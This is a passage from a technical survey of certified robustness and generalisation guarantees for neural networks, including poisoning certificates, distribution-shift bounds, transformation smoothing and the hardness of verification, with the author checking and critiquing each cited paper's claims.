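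A simpler calculation makes better use of the region by applying Hoeffding's inequality only to the held-out points outside it and multiplying the result by 1 − p. This works because the population error is 1 − p times the error rate outside the region. The table compares the two margins when exactly a fraction p of the held-out points lie inside the region.

| Verified probability p | Margin from Theorem 2 | Margin from counting outside points only |
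|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 50% | 3.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 90% | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 100% | 2.7 points | 0 |

The proof of Theorem 2 also has a gap. Hoeffding's argument sums each point's shortfall, which is the population error minus the loss at that point. For a point inside the verified region the loss is 0, so the shortfall equals the population error, but Walker and Lomuscio treat these terms as zero. This can make the bound fail more often than δ allows. For example, if a network is right throughout a verified half of the distribution and wrong everywhere else, then with 1,000 points and δ = 0.001 the bound fails with probability 0.13% instead of at most 0.1%. With δ at one in a million, it fails about ten times as often as δ allows. At δ = 0.05, it fails no more often than δ allows in this example.

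The harder problem is finding a region to verify. Walker and Lomuscio assume that p is known and that the region doesn't depend on the held-out sample, which rules out balls around the held-out points. In an appendix, they suggest estimating p from a further sample. But whether a labelled example lies in the region depends on its label as well as its input, so this sample needs labels too, and it could instead be used to bound the error directly with Hoeffding's inequality.

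For photographs, p would also be small, because the duplicates that Barz and Denzler found in CIFAR-10 imply that balls of radius 8/255 around the training images contain at most about 3% of new images. Verifying all of those balls would reduce the margin from 3.87 to 3.81 points.

Walker and Lomuscio didn't verify any network, and all their numbers come from evaluating formulas. One of their tables overstates how much extra data the alternative needs to halve Hoeffding's margin, listing 4,300% when the formula gives 300%.

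### Sampling robustness and confidence together

A network can't be robust around every possible input unless it gives all of them the same class, because a small change to an input near a decision boundary can change its class. One way round this is to require robustness only where the network is confident. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) defines the confidence of a prediction as the softmax value of the predicted class. The softmax function turns the network's class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

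The method reduces every input to two numbers, its confidence and its robustness. Robustness is the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, as computed by a local checking tool. Suppose we claim that every prediction with confidence at least c has robustness at least r. A counterexample is an input with confidence at least c and robustness below r. On a plot with robustness on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis, the counterexamples lie in the quarter-plane up and to the left of the point (r, c).

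Blohm and colleagues draw a random sample, compute the confidence and robustness of each input, and look for quarter-planes that contain no sampled points. If the sample is large enough, then with high probability every empty quarter-plane has a probability below α, for all values of r and c at once. The lowest robustness among sampled points at or above a given confidence can therefore serve as a lower bound for new inputs with at least that confidence. If a sample had only three points, with confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 and robustness of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 respectively, the lower bound would be 0.01 at confidence 0.6. At confidence 0.8 it would be 0.02, because the most confident point has a robustness of only 0.02.

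The required sample size depends on the VC dimension of the quarter-planes, which is 2. Among any three points, a quarter-plane that contains both the most robust and the least confident must also contain the third, so quarter-planes can't pick out every subset. The number of input coordinates doesn't matter because the method discards the coordinates once it has computed the two numbers. (It still matters for the cost of each local check.) With a failure probability of δ/2 for this step, the number of samples m must satisfy

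m ≥ (2 / (α·ln 2)) · (ln(2/δ) + 2·ln(2m) − ln(1 − e^(−mα/8))).

For δ = 0.01, this gives 31,635 samples when α is 0.25% and 989,534 when α is 0.01%. For a single pair of r and c fixed in advance, the exact binomial calculation would need only about 53,000 samples without a counterexample to reach the smaller α. The additional samples are needed because r and c are chosen after seeing the data.

A quarter-plane might have a small probability only because the network is rarely that confident. To rule this out, Blohm and colleagues use the other half of δ to show that at least a minimum share of inputs reaches confidence c, and divide α by that share. They set the minimum at 5% for the smaller sample and 1% for the larger. Among inputs with confidence at least c, the share of exceptions is therefore guaranteed to be below 5% or 1%. This guarantee covers the group as a whole, so an input with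 confidence of exactly 0.8 could still belong to a small subgroup in which exceptions are common.

The experiments covered 40 networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Half of the networks were trained adversarially, and the largest had about 9.5 million parameters. In 211 of 230 trials, the exceptions observed on 10,000 separate test images were within the theory's limits.

| Local checking tool | Images | Trials consistent with the guarantee |
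|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation (sound) | MNIST | 78 of 80 |
| Gradient attack | MNIST | 44 of 50 |
| Gradient attack | CIFAR-10 | 89 of 100 |

Only the first row involves certificates, since an attack gives just an upper limit on robustness. The same attack then measured robustness on the test images, so any counterexample it consistently missed would be missing from both sets of results. The CIFAR-10 trials therefore show that the attack's results on one set of images predict its results on another, but not that the networks are robust.

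The samples weren't iid either. Blohm and colleagues produced them by adding Gaussian noise to validation images, a fifth of the training set. For CIFAR-10 that is 10,000 images, so each appeared about 99 times in a sample of 989,534. For a sample of 10,000 independent images, the formula gives α ≈ 0.72%. Dividing by the minimum share of 1% raises the limit on exceptions among the most confident predictions from 1% to 72%.

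With δ = 0.01, at most two or three of the 230 trials should have failed, but 19 did. Blohm and colleagues suggest that a few validation splits may have differed from the true distribution. Excluding two groups of trials that they think were affected leaves 5 failures in 180. Some failures may also come from noise in the test estimates. Their theorem for shifted data, which the next section covers, would help only if someone could measure how much noisy copies differ from new images.

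### Error under attack, bounded from training data

All these methods evaluate on a sample that was not used for training. PAC-Bayes bounds can use training data, and several teams have extended them to inputs altered by an attacker. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) bounds both the error averaged over random perturbations and the probability that at least one of a sampled set of perturbations causes an error. Neither bound covers an attacker who searches for perturbations outside the sampled set.

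In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) add randomized smoothing to cover every perturbation up to a Euclidean radius r. Their classifier draws a network's weights from the posterior Q, uses that network to classify many copies of the input with random noise added, and returns the most common label.

The proof replaces the loss under attack with a substitute that is at least as large and that a program can estimate. The substitute is 1 if the vote is wrong or its certified radius is below r, and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, the certificate rules out any successful attack within r, so the loss under attack is also 0. The ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem requires only that a loss lie between 0 and 1, so it applies to the substitute and bounds its population average, which is at least as large as the error under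 attack. Cohen and colleagues had described smoothing as a way to reduce robust classification to ordinary supervised learning, and this proof uses it to reduce the robust generalisation bound to an ordinary one.

Smoothing also fixes a problem that random weights create. An attacker who can move the input a distance r can lower a linear classifier's score by r times the length of its weight vector, and adding noise to the weights makes that vector longer on average. If 10,000 weights form a vector of length 1, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight raises the typical length to about 1.4. Smoothing takes a vote over noisy inputs, which limits the slope of the vote share to a value set by the input noise, however long the weight vector is.

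The experiments used a network with 4.8 million parameters for MNIST and one with 41 million for CIFAR-10. Training and certifying on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. Mustafa and colleagues report their bounds only as curves of error against attack radius. For both datasets, the curves are below 100% and only slightly above the share of test images on which the classifier was wrong or uncertified. Adversarial training improved robustness without noticeably widening the gap between training and test results. Dropping the penalty on divergence from the prior lowered the training error but made the bound vacuous.

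The phrase "from training data alone" is somewhat overstated, because the bound used only images held back from training the prior. The prior came from ordinary training on 50% of the MNIST training images and 70% of those in CIFAR-10, and the bound used the rest. On CIFAR-10, a prior chosen without any data led to a classifier no better than guessing. As with the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds for ordinary error, most of the learning took place on images excluded from the bound. The other 15,000 CIFAR-10 images could instead have served as held-out data for one smoothed network, with a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points at 99% confidence.

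The published theorem also appears in two versions, which differ in their allowance for sampling error. The bound needs the average loss over all networks in Q, which Mustafa and colleagues estimate from 300 random draws. The appendix correctly bases the allowance on the number of networks drawn, and for 300 networks it can reach 9 percentage points. The main text divides by the number of training images instead, which makes the allowance much smaller. If the curves use the main-text version, the true bounds are several points higher.

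With 10,000 noisy copies per image, finite sampling limits the certified radius to about 3.2 times the standard deviation of the noise, or 0.8 when the standard deviation is 0.25. This helps explain why the CIFAR-10 bounds at that noise level stopped being useful at radii of 0.7 and above, while a standard deviation of 0.5 gave worse bounds for weak attacks but useful ones at larger radii.

### Certifying the training procedure

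Certifiers can also be used to study algorithmic stability, which measures how much the loss changes when one training example is replaced. The classical theorems need a stability constant that holds for every possible training set, and nobody can derive a useful one for most neural networks. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) instead compute the effect of replacing examples in an actual training run.

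Abstract Gradient Training applies interval propagation to a network's weights. Alongside ordinary training, it computes an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could have reached if up to k training examples had been different. Together, the intervals define a set of networks guaranteed to include every network that training could have produced from such a dataset.

To see how wide these intervals are, suppose there are 500 training examples, the step size is 0.05, and the training algorithm clips each coordinate of each example's gradient to between -0.1 and 0.1. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 0.2/500, or 0.0004, in each coordinate, and so moves a weight by at most 0.00002 in one step. Over 100 steps this adds up to 0.002. The true interval is wider because once the weights differ, the gradients of the unchanged examples also differ,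 and the program has to track that. If all 500 examples may change, clipping still keeps each weight within 0.5 of its starting value.

The program then passes a new labelled example through the whole set of networks, treating each weight as an interval. This gives a lowest and a highest possible loss, and the difference between them limits how much replacing the training data can change the loss on that example. Averaging this difference over a validation set, with an allowance for sampling error, limits the average effect of a replacement.

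This limit concerns the observed training set, but the theorem needs an average over all training sets that might have been drawn. The observed one might happen to be unusually stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker solve this with smooth sensitivity, an idea from differential privacy, the study of how to limit what a computation reveals about any one person's data. Let U(k) be a certified limit on the effect of one further replacement, valid for every dataset that differs from the observed one in at most k examples. The smooth sensitivity B is at most the largest value of

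U(k) · e^(−λk)

over all k from 0 to n, where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. Datasets further from the observed one count for less, but they all count for something.

Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the observed training set,

expected gap ≤ B · exp(λ·√(n·ln(1/δ)/2) + n·λ²/8).

Replacing one training example changes every distance k by at most 1, so the discount ensures that ln B changes by at most λ. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions that no single data point can change much, then implies that the observed ln B is unlikely to lie far below its average. This gives the first term in the exponent. The second accounts for the difference between averaging ln B and averaging B. The average of B is at least the average effect of a replacement, which is at least the expected generalisation gap.

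With λ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any n. The discount loosens the bound more. If the effect of a replacement grows in proportion to k + 1, the largest discounted value for n = 500 occurs at about 21 replacements and is 8.6 times U(0). The final bound is then about 33 times the certified effect of replacing one example.

A program doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every k, because a set of weights computed for k replacements is also valid for fewer. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker certified 100 values of k in two to four seconds for a network trained on 500 examples for 100 steps.

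The tasks ranged from separating two crescents of points in the plane to fine-tuning for language models. In the language-model experiments, a frozen model such as Gemma-4-E2B or Llama-3.2-1B turned each tweet into a list of numbers, and a small network, the classification head, used them to classify the tweet as hate speech or not. The certificate covers the head, which had one hidden layer of 16 units and was trained on 500 examples. In the image experiments, similar heads distinguished odd from even digits, and animals from vehicles using features from a frozen ImageNet network.

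The new bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier stability bounds that are also provably valid. They were comparable to approximations without that guarantee, one of which repeatedly fell below the true gap. These comparisons are shown as plots and are for cross-entropy loss rather than error rates.

The bounds loosened as heads grew from one hidden layer to five, and longer training can loosen them too, because each extra layer or training step adds slack from interval propagation. Stricter gradient clipping tightened the bounds, but it also limits how far the weights can move, and so how much the head can learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that a bound may improve because of the verifier rather than because the model generalises better.

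A more basic limitation is that Theorem 1 bounds the expected gap, averaged over all the training sets that might have been drawn. The head that someone actually trained could have a larger gap. An appendix bounds the gap of that head too, but the main term is

(1 + √(2n·ln(1/δ))) · G,

where G is the largest certified difference in loss, at any possible input, between two heads that training could produce from any data whatever. For n = 500 and δ = 0.05 the multiplier is about 56, so G has to be below 0.018 to keep this term under 1. A head trained on reversed labels would then have almost the same loss at every input as one trained on correct labels, which means that training has taught it very little.

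The validation labels would be more useful if they were used to bound the error rate directly. With 500 labels, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the actual head's error rate with a margin of 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, regardless of depth or length of training. The stability certificate instead concerns how strongly the result depends on individual training examples.

### Certified radii for poisoned training data

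That question matters most when somebody may have tampered with the training set, which is called data poisoning. In *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) look for the largest radius r such that changing each training image by at most r can't push a network's test accuracy below a chosen level. The certificate covers accuracy on a whole test set rather than a single prediction.

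One approach treats training as a system that moves through the space of possible weights and applies a barrier certificate, a tool from control theory. The certificate is a function of the weights that is zero or negative at the start of training, is positive wherever test accuracy is too low, and never changes from non-positive to positive in a training step. If such a function exists, training cannot end at weights where test accuracy is too low.

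Nobody can write down this function for a real network, so Taheri and colleagues learn it. They train the classifier on 2,000 to 4,000 poisoned datasets of varying strength, label each outcome as safe or unsafe, and fit a second neural network to serve as the barrier. They then test the barrier on new poisoned runs. If N independent runs produce no violation, the probability of a violation is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

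N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

This is the exact binomial calculation for a sample with no failures. At 99.99% confidence, 1,800 runs give ε = 0.5% and 600 runs give ε = 1.5%.

| Dataset and attack | Share of training images poisoned | Guaranteed test accuracy | Certified radius | Largest radius that passed in the sampled attacks | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient attack (ℓ∞) | 100% | 90% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
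| SVHN, gradient attack (ℓ2) | 90% | 75% | 0.92 | 1.21 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope attack (ℓ2) | 20% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.5% |

Taheri and colleagues describe these as worst-case guarantees that need no knowledge of the attack. The sampling argument supports a weaker claim, because the violation probability applies to poisoned runs drawn the same way as the tested ones, with the same attack method and share of poisoned images. An attacker doesn't have to pick from those runs at random, and could look for the rare changes that do the most damage or use a method that the sample didn't include.

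The barrier doesn't strengthen the statistical guarantee either. If 1,800 independent poisoned runs all ended with accuracy above 90%, the same formula would bound the probability that another run ends at 90% or below, and no second neural network would be needed.

The weight intervals of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker cover every possible replacement, including those no known attack would find, but so far they give useful limits only for small heads and short training runs. Taheri and colleagues could test full convolutional networks because they only had to train them repeatedly.

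## Guarantees and tests when the data distribution changes

The data a model receives in use can differ from its training data even if nobody has tampered with either. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a driverless car may encounter snow for the first time. Theorems that assume iid data then bound the error on the old distribution (the source) but not on the new one (the target).

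### What unlabelled data can reveal

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the classical bound on target error. For every model f in a family,

target error of f ≤ source error of f + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the family achieves.

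The proof compares f with the model f* that achieves λ. Wherever f is wrong on the target, either f* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most D. Wherever they disagree on the source, at least one is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

On the line, the model switches from A to B at 0.5, the true switch is at 0.4, and the source error is 10%. If target inputs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the error rises to 20%. Two rules that switch at 0.25 and 0.75 disagree on half of the source inputs and on every target input, so D is 50%. The rule that switches at 0.4 is always right, so λ is 0. The bound on the target error is therefore 10% + 50% + 0% = 60%.

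Held-out source labels are enough to estimate the first term. Estimating D requires only unlabelled inputs from both distributions, because disagreement between two models doesn't depend on the true class. But the estimate is useless for large networks. If networks can fit random labels, some pair of them will agree on every sampled source input and disagree on every sampled target input. The estimate of D is then 100%, even if both samples came from the same distribution.

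Without target labels, one can only assume that λ is small, however much unlabelled data is available. Suppose the inputs stay uniform from 0 to 1 but the true switch moves from 0.4 to 0.7, as it might if clinics adopted a stricter definition of a disease. D is 0 because the input distribution hasn't changed, but the model's error doubles to 20%. Every rule that switches at a point between 0.4 and 0.7 has source and target errors that add up to 30%, so λ is 30% and the bound is 40%.

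### From certified accuracy to small shifts

Certificates need neither D nor λ if we know how far the inputs have moved. A shift that moves every input by at most r and keeps its label can do no more damage than an attacker with the same limit. As with attacks, therefore,

error after the shift ≤ 1 − certified accuracy at r.

A held-out source sample gives a lower limit on certified accuracy, so the calculation uses no target data at all.

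Often only the average distance moved, ρ, is known. At most a share ρ/r of the inputs can then have moved farther than r, because a larger share would by itself push the average above ρ. Counting all of those inputs as errors gives

error after the shift ≤ 1 − certified accuracy at r + ρ/r.

If certified accuracy is 0.60 at r = 0.5 and inputs move by 0.05 on average, the error is at most 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50.

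The full list of certified radii gives a better bound. Suppose the network misclassifies 20% of inputs, has a certified radius of 0.25 on another 20%, and has a radius of at least 0.5 on the remaining 60%. Pushing inputs in the second group just beyond 0.25 causes new errors with the least movement, and pushing the whole group that far uses up the entire average movement of 0.05. The error is therefore at most 40%.

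Finding ρ is the harder problem. Paired images, such as the same scene photographed by two cameras, make it easy to measure, but two separate collections of images give a very poor estimate. In CIFAR-10, a typical held-out image lies at a Euclidean distance of about 10 from its closest training image. Matching two samples from the same distribution would therefore suggest that ρ is around 10 when it is really 0, an error larger than most of the certified radii, which are below 1.

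### Training against the worst small shift

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, build resistance to shifts into training. They limit the mean squared distance that inputs move to some number q and don't allow labels to change. Moving an input costs γ per unit of squared distance, and the penalised loss at x is

φ(x) = the largest value of loss(x′) − γ·‖x′ − x‖² over all x′.

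By this definition, the loss at a moved input is at most φ(x) plus γ times the squared distance. Averaging over all inputs gives

average loss after the shift ≤ average of φ + γq.

This bound holds for every γ, and a duality theorem shows that the best γ makes the right-hand side equal to the worst possible average loss. The 40% in the last example is this bound with error as the loss, plain distance as the cost and γ = 4.

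For each training example, the algorithm takes 15 gradient steps towards the x′ that maximises the penalised loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. Training takes five to ten times as long as usual. The search is guaranteed to approach the true maximum only if the penalised loss has a single peak, which requires γ to be large compared with how fast the slope of the loss changes. No γ is large enough for a ReLU network, because its slope jumps at every bend, so Sinha and colleagues use ELUs, which are smooth versions of ReLUs. With a large γ, the method guarantees protection only against small shifts. For larger shifts, it is a heuristic like ordinary adversarial training.

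Sinha and colleagues' certificate replaces the population average of φ with the training average and adds a term for the complexity of the network family. They acknowledge that this term may be too large for practical use in security, and they left it out when they plotted the certificate for handwritten digits. They could also confirm a single peak for only 98% of the training digits. For these two reasons, the plotted curves are informative but aren't guarantees about the population.

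Held-out data would remove the complexity term. For a smooth loss between 0 and 1, such as one minus the probability given to the true class, φ also lies between 0 and 1. If γ is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 held-out examples adds only 1.2 percentage points to the bound.

### Shifts in how common inputs are

A shift may change only how often each kind of image appears, not the images themselves. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) bound the error after such a shift without examining the model's internals. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no inputs. The overlap between the distributions, 1 − H², is the sum, over all possible labelled inputs, of the square root of the product of each input's two probabilities.

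Sorting all labelled inputs into two groups, those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, can't reduce the overlap. If ε is the source error and ε′ the target error, then

√(ε·ε′) + √((1 − ε)(1 − ε′)) ≥ 1 − H².

Solving for the largest ε′ gives the same formula that Weber and colleagues derive with a different method, which also covers other bounded losses. The table shows the result for a source error of 10%. For comparison, it also gives the share of inputs that would have to come from an entirely new source to produce each distance, and the error if the model got all of those inputs wrong.

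| Hellinger distance | Share from a new source | Error if all of those are wrong | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 11.8% | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 17.1% | 32.4% |
| 0.3 | 17.2% | 25.5% | 46.4% |

The last column is higher because the worst shift makes the inputs that the model already gets wrong more common, rather than adding new ones. At H = 0.1, it roughly doubles the frequency of these errors. Since such a shift reaches the limit, no bound that uses only ε and H can be lower.

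Weber and colleagues computed bounds that hold with 99% confidence for EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, and two language models, BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on pairs of sentences. They describe the ImageNet bounds as the first non-vacuous ones of their kind at that scale. The method works for networks of any size because it needs only their losses on a sample. For CIFAR-10 and Yelp, they also generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies. The observed errors all stayed within the bounds, usually by a wide margin, as expected for changes that weren't chosen to maximise the error.

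In another test the bound was nearly exact. Training digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, so a classifier could be perfect using colour alone. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. When the source error is 0, the bound on the target error equals the share of swapped digits, which is also the actual error of a classifier that relies entirely on colour.

The weakness of this bound is its dependence on H. Weber and colleagues call estimating H from realistic data largely an open problem, and tiny changes to the data can make it large. If a new camera altered one pixel of every image by a single intensity step, and no old image matched the altered ones, H would be 1 and the bound vacuous, although a certificate of radius 1/255 would cover the change. If instead 2% of images are replaced by completely different ones, H is only 0.1, but the average distance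 moved may be too large for the formula with ρ/r to be useful.

This matters for their comparison with the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, which quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. The comparison used synthetic Gaussian data, for which a formula converts one distance into the other, but neither distance would be known for photographs.

Blohm and colleagues use a third measure, the total variation distance Λ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Plain error rises by at most Λ, so a shift of 0.005 raises an error of 10% to at most 10.5%. Their own guarantee is more fragile, because it concerns exceptions among confident predictions. Their sampling method shows that inputs with a confident but non-robust prediction have probability below α, and that at least a share p of inputs is confident. After a shift, the first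 probability may be as high as α + Λ and the second as low as p − Λ. The share of exceptions among confident inputs is therefore below

(α + Λ)/(p − Λ).

With α = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, the limit is 1% without a shift, 2% at Λ = 0.0001 and 12% at Λ = 0.001. At Λ = 0.005 it is 102%, which is vacuous, because changing half a percent of the data could remove half of the most confident 1% of predictions and replace them with exceptions. Lowering the confidence threshold until 40% of inputs reach it would keep the limit at 1.3% for the same shift, but would weaken the claim about the most confident inputs.

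The theorem doesn't justify the experiments, which sampled noisy copies of images. Pixel values in ordinary image files are multiples of 1/255, while Gaussian noise produces values in between. Unless the program rounds these values, Λ is 1.

### Certificates for brightness, blur and rotation

*Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (Weber, 2023) contrasts guarantees for a population with guarantees for a single input. Guarantees for a single input can cover very large changes if the change has a known form, but pixel certificates can't cover changes that large. Adding 0.4 to every colour value of an ImageNet photograph moves it by about 155 in Euclidean distance. A certified radius of 3, the largest in the results of Cohen and colleagues given earlier, covers a uniform brightness change of less than two steps out of 255. For CIFAR-10, a change of 0.4 is nearly 13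 times the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

Li, Weber and colleagues, in *TSS* (2021), avoid this by adding the noise to the transformation's setting. To certify against brightness changes, the program classifies many copies of the image, each brightened or darkened by a random amount, and takes a vote. Two brightness changes in a row equal one change by their sum, so the randomized smoothing theorem applies to the amount of brightening, which is a single number. With a standard deviation of 0.4, a class that wins 84% of the votes keeps its majority for every change up to 0.4, regardless of the number of pixels.

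The squared radii of successive blurs also add up, but they can't be negative. Li and colleagues found that exponential noise works better for blurs than Gaussian noise. When the noise has mean 10, adding a blur of squared radius a multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most e^(a/10). If the predicted class has a vote share of pA, the other classes start with 1 − pA and therefore stay below one half as long as a is less than 10·ln(1/(2(1 − pA))). Certifying blurs with squared radius up to 36 requires the predicted class to win about 98.6% of the votes.

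Rotation is harder because a computer has to interpolate between pixels, so rotating an image twice doesn't give quite the same picture as rotating it once by the total angle. Li and colleagues rotate the image to several hundred closely spaced angles, 556 in a typical CIFAR-10 run, and prove a limit on the Euclidean distance from any rotation in between to the nearest of these copies. Then they use ordinary randomized smoothing to check that every copy has the same class and a certified radius larger than that limit. The same coverage argument works here because the rotations of one image form a one-dimensional curve, which a few hundred balls can cover.

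The table gives their ImageNet results on 500 test images, with a sampling margin of 5.5 percentage points. The last column shows an ordinary network's accuracy after an attacker searches the same range of changes.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 8.2% |
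| Translation, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Blur, translation, brightness and contrast together, over smaller ranges | 32.8% | 4.0% |
| Rotation, up to 30° either way | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, up to 30% either way | 26.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, the certified networks are clearly better. For rotation, the small gain in robustness doesn't justify the loss of accuracy. The certified network's ordinary accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network, and its accuracy under attack was less than a percentage point higher. The attack had only one angle to search, so it probably missed little, and the real gain in robustness is probably small too.

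Many natural changes to an input cannot be written as a formula. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) infers the likely ones from data. For each input, the method finds the 500 nearest images and works out the directions in which they vary most. It then adds noise in proportion to that variation and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. The certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. If the neighbours have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a radius of 0.5 reaches 1.0 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second.

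Niazi and colleagues tested a network that detects smiles in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. At a noise level of 0.5, certified accuracy on 100 faces was 92% with shaped noise and 45% with equal noise in all directions. This comparison overstates the advantage of shaped noise because, as they point out, the same noise level doesn't mean changes of the same size. Users of ordinary smoothing also normally retrain the network to cope with noise, which they didn't do.

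The guarantee also has two gaps. First, five hundred neighbours vary in at most 499 directions, far fewer than a photograph has colour values, so the ellipsoid has no width in every other direction. A real second photograph of the same person will almost certainly lie at least slightly outside it. Second, the proof keeps the noise fixed while the input changes, but a deployed program would look up the changed image's own neighbours and take a different vote, which the certificate doesn't cover. Niazi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that noise adapted to each input can make certificates unsound unless the noise changes slowly as the input changes.

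### Tests on corrupted and unfamiliar images

*CTBENCH* found in tests on corrupted digits that training networks for small certified regions can improve their performance on changes far outside those regions, including changes absent from training. Certified training helped especially with digits reduced to their outlines, while adversarial training did better on digits with stripes. Using a training radius of 0.3 instead of 0.1 made little difference for most corruptions, which is evidence against the simple explanation that certified regions cover the corrupted images. Reducing a digit to its outline turns the white pixels inside it black, a change of about 1, which is much larger than either radius.

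*CTBENCH* reports similar results for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it measures accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. A network can therefore have a better ratio than another and still misclassify more corrupted images. This hardly matters for digits, where every network is about 99% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's clean accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 78.8% for a leading certified network at radius 2/255 and 54.3% for one at 8/255. To match the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images, these two would need ratios 16% and 68% higher than the ordinary network's.

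Li and colleagues tested a network trained for certificates against combined blur, translation, brightness and contrast. They report its plain accuracy under changes such as fog, snow and frost at the highest level of corruption.

| Images | Ordinary network | AugMix, trained on varied distortions | Network certified for combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 53.9% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
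| Corrupted ImageNet | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |

The certified network beats the ordinary one on both, but some of the corruptions are blurs or changes in brightness and contrast, similar to changes it saw in training. AugMix does better on ImageNet, although it offers no useful certificates. Training on varied images may therefore explain most of the benefit.

Niazi and colleagues tested a more natural shift by training smile detectors on faces without some attribute, such as eyeglasses, and measuring certified accuracy on faces with it. Across six attributes, certified accuracy stayed well above zero but fell by varying amounts, most for eyeglasses, high cheekbones and the absence of a beard. With 100 test images, the sampling margin is about 12 points, so small differences between attributes could be due to chance. The measurement also used labels for the new faces, so it does not show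 that anyone could have predicted the drop from the original faces.

None of these experiments used images from a new camera or a new hospital. A move between hospitals can combine all the shifts in this section. A different scanner changes many pixel values at once, a different mix of patients makes some conditions more common, and doctors may use a different threshold for diagnosing illness. Certificates could cover the first change if it were small or had a known form, and the Hellinger bound could cover the second if the Hellinger distance between the hospitals' data distributions were known. Only labels from the new hospital can reveal the third. A held-out labelled sample from that hospital would also bound the error there, without any assumption about how the hospitals differ.

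## Measurements of how certification scales with input and model size

Withholding every uncertified prediction works only if a program can compute certificates quickly enough for the model in use. Three difficulties grow with the size of the input or the model, and they are easy to confuse because each lowers certified accuracy. An exact verifier may run out of time, a faster method may return bounds too loose to prove anything, and the same Euclidean radius allows a smaller change to each pixel when an image has more pixels.

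### Why exact verification can take so long

Katz and colleagues proved in their Reluplex paper that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a region is NP-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so no method is fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The usual way to prove such a result is to translate a problem already known to be hard, here 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false values to the variables makes every clause true. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that encode such formulas with one hidden unit per clause and two per variable.

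Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so the unit ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 for that assignment and 0 for the other seven. Two more units compute the smaller of a and 1 − a, which is zero only if a is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all these quantities zero, so a verifier that always found such inputs quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly.

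A certificate proves that no counterexample exists. A single input is enough to prove that one does exist, but no known method gives a short proof of absence in every case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that certification is hard in this sense even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Lipschitz certification is fast only because it uses an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

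NP-completeness alone doesn't determine how long verification must take. One simple algorithm lists every region in which the network is linear. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of k units each has at most about k^(hd) such regions. For the collision avoidance networks (k = 50, h = 6, d = 5), this bound is about 10^51, which is far below the 2 × 10^90 on/off patterns but still too many to list. Froese and colleagues proved that this kind of enumeration is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, which means that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

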